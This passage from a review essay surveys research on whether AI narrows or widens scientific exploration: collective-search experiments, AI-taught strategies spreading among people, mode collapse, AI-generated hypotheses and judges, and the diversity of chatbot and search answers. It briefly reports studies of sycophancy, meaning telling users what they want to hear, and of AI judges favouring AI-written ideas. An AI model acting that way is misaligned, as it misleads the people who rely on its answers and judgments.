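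So even in this model, separation is harmful unless new ideas come from combining different old ones. The model assumes a value for r, which nobody has measured for a real field. But Derex and colleagues point out that specialisation can separate researchers who all have access to the same internet. Physicists studying nuclear spin in the 1940s were not trying to help doctors, yet their work led to magnetic resonance imaging. If researchers in every field took their questions and methods from one AI assistant, the effect might resemble that of a higher rate of travel in the model.

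Historical records of the board game Go fit the same pattern. Beheim (2025) found in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that after the Second World War, openings were generally most varied when players belonged to many small communities. However, more varied openings do not necessarily mean better play.

### When better-connected groups do better

An earlier and larger set of experiments had produced the opposite result. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for its most rewarding point and could see what their neighbours in a network had found. The map had several peaks, so players could settle on a low one, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. Mason and Watts chose a problem with features that researchers thought would favour slow communication, but the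 groups whose networks spread information quickly did better.

Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to how players could reach a good solution. On the map, players can reach any point in one guess, so even if everybody has gathered on a low peak, a single lucky guess can reveal a higher one, and a fast network then spreads the news. In the remedy game, players can't reach a mixture of A3 and B3 by a lucky guess, because someone first has to work through the earlier steps on both lines, and the early steps on the second line score badly.

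The experiments also compared different things. Mason and Watts tested whether news should travel faster or slower. Each player in their networks had three neighbours, and only the number of steps between distant players varied. Derex and Boyd tested complete isolation followed by contact, with pairs kept apart from each other for half the game.

How people copy is another possible explanation. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 people who each looked at a few of their contacts and switched to a new solution only if it beat their own. Slow networks did better in the end when people copied the most successful contact, but fast networks did better when people copied the solution that most of these contacts shared. Mason and Watts's players behaved more like the second group, since they were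 much more likely to copy a solution if two or three neighbours had it. When people copy the majority, a new discovery spreads slowly because only one person has it at first, and everyone else keeps exploring in the meantime.

In these simulations, people who looked at three contacts also did better on complex problems than people who looked at nine. They had less to copy, so they searched more for themselves.

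But copying cannot be the whole explanation. In *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016) simulated 15 problems using the same copying rule, in which people imitate the best contact they see. The sparse network ended with higher scores on NK landscapes like Lazer and Friedman's. On Mason and Watts's map, the complete network led early and the sparse one later caught up. The number of peaks did not explain the difference, because the two networks ranked in opposite order on Mason and Watts's map, which had about 1,090 peaks on average, and on an NK landscape with about 1,140.

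The same simulations suggest a remedy that does not restrict communication. When people who had found nothing worth copying made a random long jump in 20% of their own searches, their groups did much better than under any other strategy. The jumps supplied new solutions, and copying spread the good ones. Kummerfeld and Zollman's model applies the same method of occasional exploration to a different kind of problem.

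Researchers can also reach different conclusions because they measure success differently. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, copying raised a group's average score but lowered its best score, even below the best score of people who searched alone. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a data science competition and scored groups by both measures. Groups with slow networks found better solutions in every trial. This result supports Derex and Boyd's side of the dispute, and the task was closer to real research than the map and virtual remedy tasks were.

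Together, these experiments give a reason to separate people if a rival approach will look worse than the favourite during a long period of development, as with a new theory that needs its own instruments and methods. If anyone can test the rival directly, it makes more sense to share all results and have a few people take long jumps. In the 20-patient trial, keeping doctors apart would be pointless, because the rival treatment needs only someone willing to try it.

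### A strategy that people hardly ever found

In the remedy game, the players found both lines themselves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people would keep a strategy they almost never find on their own if a machine showed it to them.

The 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of nodes. Each link between nodes added or subtracted a fixed number of points, and players could see only the links from nodes they had already visited. Links worth 200 points were easy to reach, but players could reach links worth 400 only after taking three losses of 50.

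A player who always avoided losses could collect at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who accepted the losses could get 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. But after three moves the first player would have 600 points and the second −150, and the second would not pull ahead until the seventh move. A player who tried the losing route only briefly would have concluded that it was a mistake.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them all the players were human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were computer programs. The later generations, all human, learned as follows:

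1. Each player saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some might be machines, but not which.
2. The player watched that person or program solve four networks, repeated the moves and then tried the same networks alone.
3. The player solved four new networks, which the next generation could learn from.

Since nobody ever met the same network twice, players had to learn a general strategy and could not simply memorise a route.

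The programs had learned by trial and error over 20,000 practice games, which took about five minutes. They saw only the links directly ahead and did no explicit planning. At first they also settled on avoiding losses, and found the better strategy only with more practice. Human players explored less well than random moves would have. Their odds of taking a route with three losses were less than a third as high.

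One of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, in the fourth generation, and four others learned it from that player. In all 15 mixed populations, people in the second generation learned the strategy from the programs. Nine of these populations kept it in every later generation, and six lost it. People in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in the human-only ones in the second generation, and about 229 more in the fifth. Between 30% and 50% of them also described the strategy in writing, which shows that many understood it.

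Four handovers are a short test of whether knowledge lasts. If populations kept losing the strategy at the same rate, only two or three of the nine would still have it ten generations later. But real communities are much larger than eight people, and larger communities are less likely to lose a skill by accident.

The result suggests that AI does not always narrow what people try. Because the programs explored without the human dislike of losses, they added a strategy that the human players would almost certainly have missed. The programs were small and learned from the game itself. A language model trained on human writing might have picked up the same dislike, but the experiment did not test one.

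### Hard to discover, easy to learn and visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can change human culture permanently only if it meets three conditions:

- It has to be hard for people to discover, since otherwise they would find it without the machine.
- It has to be easy enough for people to learn and pass on.
- It has to be visibly better, so that people choose to learn it.

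Perhaps few discoveries meet all three conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies on their own, while strategies that required a long, exact sequence of moves were too hard to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a discovery that people use but have not learned. Biologists rely on its predictions but have not gained a new intuition from it about how proteins fold. In their simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues also found that a better strategy failed to spread when rewards were noisy or people paid too little attention to differences in performance.

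The experiment met the third condition by showing players a scoreboard of each candidate's average score before they chose, and 86.7% chose the highest scorer. They did not have to believe that losing points early was a good idea, or even know that anyone was doing it, because the programs had already tested the strategy thousands of times, at almost no expense, and the scores summarised the result.

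A weak hypothesis usually has no such score. Until somebody tests it, people have only the existing evidence, which is against it. Even after a small test, the option that looks better may be worse. In the earlier example, the rival treatment has a 10% chance of curing 70% of patients and a 90% chance of curing 40%, while the established one cures 50%. Suppose doctors give each treatment to ten patients and everyone then adopts whichever has more recoveries.

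A better rival will come out ahead 76% of the time and a worse one 25% of the time, but the rival is nine times as likely to be worse. So when the rival looks better, the chance that it is better is (0.10 × 0.76)/(0.10 × 0.76 + 0.90 × 0.25), or only about 25%. People who copied visible success would spread an inferior treatment about three times out of four. Copying worked well in the network game because the scores were accurate enough to show which strategy was better.

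Machines can therefore help most with weak hypotheses that they can test easily and repeatedly, because they can run the unpromising trials themselves and give people a finished result that is obviously better.

The strategy's success also eliminated the alternatives. In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues traced who had learned from whom and found that, by the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine rather than to any of the 75 people in the first generation.

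Some of this would have happened without machines, because most chains of teachers die out within a few generations in a group of eight where nearly everyone copies the top scorer. But all of the final chains led back to machines because players chose their teachers by score. If they had chosen at random, only about three-eighths would have, since three of the eight original players were machines.

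The players lost little in this game, because their usual strategy was inferior and anyone could rediscover it in a few minutes. The six populations that lost the machines' strategy could return to avoiding losses. In the remedy game, copying the highest scorer would have done much more harm. If a machine had quickly reached A3 and everyone had copied it because of its high score, the players working towards B3 would have given up, and nobody could have made the remedy that required both.

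## Tests of the hypotheses AI models propose and reject

Unlike the programs in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, the language models that scientists ask for ideas learn mainly from human writing, and then from people's ratings of their replies. Both stages can favour typical answers, though the evidence is stronger for the ratings stage.

### How training favours typical answers

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that this goal favours common continuations and smooths over outliers. But prediction alone does not remove a rare idea. If nine texts in ten attribute ulcers to acid and one attributes them to bacteria, a perfect predictor will name bacteria in about one answer in ten. Someone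 who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of seeing the bacterial theory at least once.

The software that picks words from these predictions can narrow the answers further. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, the usual methods of picking words suit questions with a correct answer, so they return mostly conventional results.

Developers then adjust the model to produce replies that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters prefer familiar text even when it is no more correct. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public collection of ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same question and had the same correctness score. They measured how typical each response was by the probability that a model without preference training gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical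 response more helpful.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose raters' scores equal a reply's real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. Among equally useful replies, the standard method of preference training then raises each original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If γ is 2, the 90% for acid and 10% for bacteria become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so only 1.2% of the model's answers now name bacteria as the cause. The chance that at least one of 20 answers names bacteria falls from 88% to 22%.

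The calculation applies to equally useful replies, such as jokes about coffee. Raters who can tell that one explanation of ulcers is better will also reward it for being better. In an unfamiliar field, they may not be able to tell, and could then favor the more familiar explanation.

This kind of narrowing, which researchers call mode collapse, is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that a model trained on example answers can produce answers that are less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

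### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They used text embeddings to score how similar the answers were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for the closest match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

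These numbers are hard to interpret because any two sensible answers to the same request have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers from the original responses that expressed different ideas. Even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than it first seemed.

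Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers; other comparisons included pickpockets and glaciers. However, rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people may have been just as repetitive, since neither study includes human answers for comparison.

### A comparison with scientists' own hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared AI models' hypotheses with those of scientists. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) from after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's question, background and hypotheses. The researchers removed cases where the background gave away the authors' answer. They then gave 26 models only the background and the question,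 and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.

Finally, they invited the authors to rate five AI hypotheses about their own question from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's willingness to pursue them. In all, 5,259 scientists, only about 5% of those invited, gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings, though the respondents resembled the others in age, productivity, citations and previous work with AI.

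Bao and colleagues measured how varied each model's hypotheses were by how widely they spread out from the questions they answered. Nineteen models that reply directly produced hypotheses in a narrow region. Hypotheses from seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, spread about as widely as those from the human authors. Model size did not explain the difference.

This is good news, although the measure does not separate new mechanisms or relationships from new subject matter. In the same study, hypotheses from different companies' models were no less alike than those from the same company's models, which is less encouraging for Singer and Garzino Demo's plan to gain variety by mixing models.

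### Predicting that nothing will happen

Even the more varied models rarely proposed a *substantive null hypothesis*, a prediction that an expected effect is absent. Bao and colleagues did not count the formal null hypothesis that researchers hope to reject in almost every statistical test. In one of their examples, the study's researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility towards the other party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

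Such hypotheses are unpopular but often not weak, since many effects researchers look for turn out not to exist. Human authors proposed at least one in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so less often, and nearly all did so in fewer than 0.4%. Giving the models the paper's full introduction made no consistent difference, and systems that could search the web had the same problem. In a check on journal articles from 2026, the human rate was about 1.0% and no model exceeded 0.35%.

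Knowing where a null is worth proposing is harder than matching the human rate, which a program could do by putting "no" into its hypothesis for one paper in 125. When the authors had proposed a null, none of the 26 models did so in 90.6% of cases. When at least one model proposed a null, the authors had done so in only about 4% of cases. These figures imply that at least one model proposed a null for about 1.9% of all papers (0.8% × 9.4% ÷ 4%), more than twice the authors' rate. So a large enough group of models does predict absences, but mostly for different questions than scientists do.

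AI models most likely propose few null hypotheses (predictions of no effect) because few appear in the published research they are trained on. Journals favour positive findings, and researchers often leave other results unpublished. Another possible cause is training models to give agreeable replies, which can produce *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing three models before and after training to follow instructions. After the training, two models proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses, but the third proposed 3% more. Three models are too few to settle the question, but the results do not support blaming this training alone.

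The instructions may also have contributed, because they called for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". A model that has learned what journals publish may avoid nulls when asked for something publishable. The authors also had an advantage, because they knew about failures in their field that were never written up and often had preliminary results. Some may have settled on their hypothesis after seeing the data. The comparison therefore shows that the models proposed fewer nulls under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what they could do if asked for one. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier.

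### Fewer null statements in abstracts

Bao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 38,863,847 medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a program to search every abstract for statements that an effect, relationship or difference was absent. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts contained no such statement. This share had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance. It then rose in both fields, and more steeply in medicine, where more papers involve AI.

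This is weak evidence that AI changed which hypotheses scientists test. The program cannot distinguish a prediction of no effect from a disappointing result, and human readers could not reliably do so either. Most of the null statements are probably results, since about 26% of medical abstracts contain one, but only 0.8% of the preprints had a substantive null hypothesis. If the preprints are representative, the share of abstracts without null statements would rise by less than one percentage point even if every such hypothesis disappeared, so a larger rise needs another explanation.

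The timing is also a problem. Most medical studies published in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed, so AI could have influenced how their authors wrote them up but could hardly have influenced which hypotheses they chose. To test whether AI editing changes the rate of null statements, the researchers had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the rate did not change. But those abstracts came from arXiv, which mostly covers computing, mathematics and physics, and polishing is only one way to use AI in writing. The study also doesn't identify which authors used AI, so it cannot compare them with colleagues who did not.

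### Scientists prefer probable ideas too

Because an AI hypothesis affects research only if somebody takes it up, Bao and colleagues examined which of the five hypotheses each scientist would be willing to pursue. When two hypotheses were otherwise alike, scientists were 0.31 points more willing to pursue one they rated a point more probable. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point of novelty added 0.12, so a hypothesis had to be about 2.6 points more novel to make up for being one point less probable.

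Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. Senior scientists were slightly less willing than junior scientists to pursue AI hypotheses, even when the ratings were the same. The likelihood that a hypothesis was true mattered more in biology and medicine than in the social sciences, possibly because failed experiments in the life sciences are expensive.

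So if a model proposed more unlikely hypotheses, researchers would not necessarily test them. The respondents behaved like Kitcher's chemists, who each had a good reason to choose the most promising method. But the respondents all knew that the ideas came from AI, and saying they would pursue a hypothesis takes much less commitment than spending a year on it.

### Telling promising ideas from poor ones

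Failing to propose unusual hypotheses and failing to recognise good ones are separate problems, and solving the first can make the second worse. Suppose a model proposes 100 unusual hypotheses, of which five are promising. If a lenient judge approves all five and 85 of the others, a laboratory that tests one approved hypothesis at random has a 5.6% chance of picking a promising one, hardly better than the 5% chance without a judge. A stricter judge that approves three of the five and ten of the others rejects two promising hypotheses but raises the chance to 23%.

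The AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested were lenient. Three models rated the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists. The models' scores clustered slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

The correlation between AI and expert scores never exceeded 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Experts also disagree with each other. In a separate set of 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 if their scores follow bell curves. The best AI judge may therefore have matched the experts about as well as one reviewer matches another, although judging papers and judging hypotheses are different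 tasks.

A clearer concern is that AI judges may favor AI hypotheses. Two of the judges rated hypotheses for 5,000 questions, and both scored the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The average novelty scores were 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors' from DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 and 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two groups scored about the same on feasibility and probability. No expert rated both groups side by side, so the study doesn't show that the judges were wrong about novelty. But a laboratory that uses one model to propose ideas and a similar one to select them has no independent check.

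Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers and found that AI scores followed the human average less closely where people disagreed. This weakness matters for unpopular ideas. Part of the drop may be arithmetic, because answers that divide people tend to have averages near the middle, and correlations shrink when the averages lie close together.

### AI peer reviewers and novelty

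A study by Boudreau and colleagues suggested that human reviewers may give novel grant proposals lower scores. AI reviewers differ in how often they call work novel. *PRISM* (2026) compares human and AI reviewers' claims about the novelty of papers. Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of these claims, compared with 83% for an AI system named SEA and 41% for another, DeepReview. A journal's choice of AI system could therefore matter more than its decision to use one.

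*PRISM* shows how often reviewers recognise novelty, but not whether recognising it raises or lowers their scores.

Other studies have examined whether AI reviewers favour papers that AI wrote. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers gave such papers higher scores than matched papers by people. Human annotators then judged the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, preferring the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps made the AI reviewers likely to look mistaken.

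*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites Sharma, Joachims and Dean's analysis of real reviews. AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the leniency disappeared once the researchers accounted for the papers' quality.

A direct test would give AI reviewers proposals of similar quality that differ in novelty, and record the scores. It would also need proposals whose outcomes are known, because a reviewer who marks down novel ideas may be right about most of them.

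### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy for narrow output is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer. The user can also require every probability to be below 10%. For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. Separate tests showed no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

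*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a comparison in which verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking a model to list all the answers. The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks for may therefore not be essential.

Zhang and colleagues mention hypothesis generation only as a possible use. It would require care, because the probability in their prompt is the chance that a model would give an answer, not the chance that a hypothesis is true. Asking for answers with a probability below 10% therefore yields ideas that are rare, some because people have neglected them and others because they are plainly wrong.

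Measured variety can also rise more than the number of ideas does. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. By one measure, the poet prompt nearly tripled the variety of the models' combined answers. The most common idea's share also fell, from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. The researchers did not test the quality of the new metaphors.

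Developers can also train for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality responses in the training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Both methods need a way to judge which unusual responses are good. Human raters can judge a joke in seconds, but training on scientific hypotheses would depend on the kind of judge that had trouble telling strong ideas from weak ones.

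### Training a judge on expert taste

Two research groups have tried to build better judges. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the standard and trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model, reached 81.6% without this training.

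Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that the judge preferred. Its proposals beat those of the untrained model in comparisons of potential impact, although its proposals have no citation record yet.

Citations are a risky way to judge unpopular hypotheses, because highly novel articles often take years to be recognised. The citation judge scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, but this shows only that it can predict early citations.

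Bao and colleagues trained their judge on the scientists' ratings instead. The table shows how often several judges agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was better, compared with the 50% agreement expected from guessing.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 61% | 59% | 61% |
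| Trained on experts in all fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| Trained on and tested in biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

The first three judges compared the two hypotheses directly. They did much worse when they scored each hypothesis separately, partly because they often gave both nearly the same score. The paper's headline gain of up to 27% is not measured against the direct comparisons. The judge trained on all fields is only slightly better than o4-mini Deep Research on novelty in the table, and its advantage on feasibility depends on the field. It is also more consistent, since the untrained judges sometimes changed their choice when the researchers reworded the same question.

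The expert-trained judge learned what scientists currently believe, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. In 1975 it would probably have given the bacterial theory of ulcers a low score for probability, as most gastroenterologists would have. But it scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, which could make it useful for exploration. A funder could set aside a small budget for hypotheses that score low on probability but high on novelty and feasibility. These would be unlikely ideas that a laboratory can readily test, which is close to what Peirce recommended. A single score for overall promise would not distinguish them from other low-scoring hypotheses.

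## Studies of what search engines, chatbots and platforms show

Most people who consult an AI system want to know what others have found. The system then acts as a curator, selecting, ranking, summarising or removing existing claims before anyone reads them. Curation affects which hypotheses people come across and could test, although it doesn't create any.

### What a filter hides

Suppose a system holds 1,000 claims, of which 900 are each 95% likely to be true and 100 are each 3% likely. On average, 855 of the first group and three of the second are true, so the collection is 85.8% accurate. Removing the 100 unlikely claims raises accuracy to 95%, but it discards about three surprising truths along with about 97 errors.

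This is a good trade for someone who has to act on the claims today. For a community deciding what to test, its value depends on the resources each test takes. Testing all 100 unlikely claims would find three true ones on average, so it is worthwhile only if finding one is worth more than the resources for about 33 tests.

The improved accuracy also does not show whether the filter works well. If the 100 removed claims each had a 30% chance of being true, the filter would hide 30 true claims instead of three, and the remaining claims would still be 95% accurate. The operator could discover the mistake only by testing some of the removed claims.

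### Counting the claims in chatbots' answers

Researchers led from the University of Copenhagen measured how varied the facts in chatbots' answers are. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, worked in four steps:

1. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways. This produced 1.7 million answers.
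2. A language model split the answers into about 70 million single claims.
3. A program put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. This is stricter than the text embeddings that Jiang and colleagues used. By that kind of measure, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to the claim that he is not.
4. The researchers calculated the *Hill–Shannon diversity* of the groups, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. For example, four claims with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6.

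They applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results scored 3,110 on average, and the most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the 40 pages covered a smaller share of what the web contains than the models' answers did of what the models could produce.

In September 2026 the University of Copenhagen reported the study in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), which describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7% less varied than Google's. This reverses the comparison, because the study found search 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less varied than search.

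Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the scores measure what many users might see between them. Someone who reads one answer or the first three results sees far less. What users see collectively still matters for exploration, because only a few people need to notice a neglected idea.

Variety rose from one version to the next in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Peterson's model of knowledge collapse depends on the assumption that AI answers are narrow and staying narrow, and this rise counts against it. Larger models gave less varied answers. Medium-sized models scored about 910, small ones about 219 more and large ones about 186 less. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same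 facts.

### Letting the model look things up

Retrieval, in which a system finds documents and uses them to write its answer, increased variety. When the researchers gave the models passages from the top 20 search results, the average score rose 70%, from 940 to about 1,597. They also varied which passages the models received, so a product that retrieves the same few pages for everybody might gain less.

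Retrieval can add only what the search finds. Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, and retrieval helped most with topics that had varied search results (a correlation of 0.73 across countries). Without retrieval, the models' answers reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition for five of the eight countries compared. People who ask in English may therefore almost never see a claim that is common knowledge in another language.

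AI systems also increasingly find text that other AI systems wrote. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages they could check, a detection program classified about 16% as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, since the program missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. An AI-generated page may be accurate, but it adds little variety if the model that wrote it left out the same things that the model reading it would leave out.

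### Many claims about one hypothesis

People can see more distinct claims without seeing more viable hypotheses. Suppose that in 1975 one source made 40 equally common claims about ulcers, all of them about acid, including the glands that produce it, the nerves that control it and the operations that reduce it. Another source made 20 equally common claims, 15 about acid and five about bacteria. The first source would score 40 and the second 20, but only readers of the second would learn of a rival theory.

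Wright and colleagues also did not check whether the claims were true. An invented date counts as a new claim, as does a correct but trivial detail. To count hypotheses, researchers would have to group claims by the explanation they support and then judge which explanations have some chance of being right.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, dealt with part of this problem by counting only valid answers. They tested ten models on two sets of tasks with many correct answers. In one set, the models had to write a text about a well-known member of a profession, such as a poem about a chemist. In the other, the models had to prove nine mathematical statements that can each be proved in several ways.

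Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. These shares are low partly because the lists include many little-known people, such as most of the nearly 5,000 composers. Repetition is better evidence that the models choose from a narrow group. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles on a physicist. On average, ten answers to the same request covered 2.9 different people.

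When the user kept asking for someone else, ten answers covered an average of 8.2 people. Follow-up questions were therefore enough to get many more names from the models than they otherwise gave. Asking many more times produced errors as well as variety. When the researchers asked for a new person 100 times and excluded everyone already named, 71% of the names from one small model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

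Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the models kept returning Euclid's. The proofs are closer to scientific hypotheses, because a different method may work on a problem where the usual one fails.

The two studies also give different impressions of newer models. Kirsten and colleagues tested five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same developer. In three pairs, the newer model named fewer people by default. For example, Gemini 2.5 named 62 people across all the requests, and Gemini 3 named 34. Newer models may be putting more facts into their answers while still choosing the same famous examples. Five pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the models in some pairs also differed in size.

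### Which websites AI search cites

Studies disagree about whether AI search concentrates attention on fewer sources, largely because they compare it with different things.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from 12 models in conversations with real users. About 9% were to news outlets, and a small number of outlets received a disproportionate share of those. The models rarely cited outlets with low credibility ratings.

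Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI citations of news sites were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as visits to those sites, depending on the AI system. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. The upper figure is roughly equivalent to going from ten equal outlets, which score 1,000, to five, which score 2,000.

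Many website visits come from readers who go straight to a favourite site, so visits are a poor guide to what a search engine would have shown. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini, and also recorded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Both AI systems relied less on popular websites than Google Search did.

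| Share from the 1,000 most popular websites | All sources | Top source only |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 32.6% |

AI search can spread citations more widely than ordinary search while giving a few news outlets a larger share of citations than expected from their readership. Allaham and Diakopoulos found both patterns in one dataset. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, but 59% of the cited websites appeared only once.

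Less popular sources are not necessarily better for exploration. The AI systems that Grossman and colleagues tested also cited government and educational institutions less than Google Search did. Publishers caused some of this change by blocking crawlers. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, all of which block the crawler that would let it use their pages. In such cases, a little-known website may appear because a better one blocked the crawler, which does not help neglected ideas get explored.

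### One answer from pages that disagree

A wide range of sources helps only if the answer preserves their differences. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. On average, 53% of the websites an AI Overview drew on were missing from Google's first ten results, and 27% were missing from the first 100. Yet the AI answers covered no more concepts than Google's first ten results.

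The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions and had a language model label the replies as yes, no or mixed. Google's first ten results all received the same label in only 16% of cases. An AI system gives a single reply, and 74% of these replies took one side. Some of the disagreement among the search results may be superficial, because the researchers labelled short excerpts that may not have answered the question. But a user who sees ten results at least has a chance to notice a real dispute.

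The AI replies were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a question five minutes later, the verdict changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. AI Overviews answered no and then yes when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. This instability gives different users different answers, but it does almost nothing to help them explore alternatives, because each user sees one confident answer and has no reason to suspect that someone else got the opposite one.

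AI systems differ in how often they take sides on contested questions. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate topics opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The topics included whether armies should use robots and whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis. Some of these overviews may have presented both sides further down.

Summaries can also lose words that express uncertainty. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *Answer Bubbles* that hedging fell by up to 60% when AI systems used search. In the cleanest comparison, between the same GPT model with and without search, it fell by 40%, from 2.5% of all words to 1.5%. The 60% figure compares that GPT model with Google's AI Overviews, which run on a different model.

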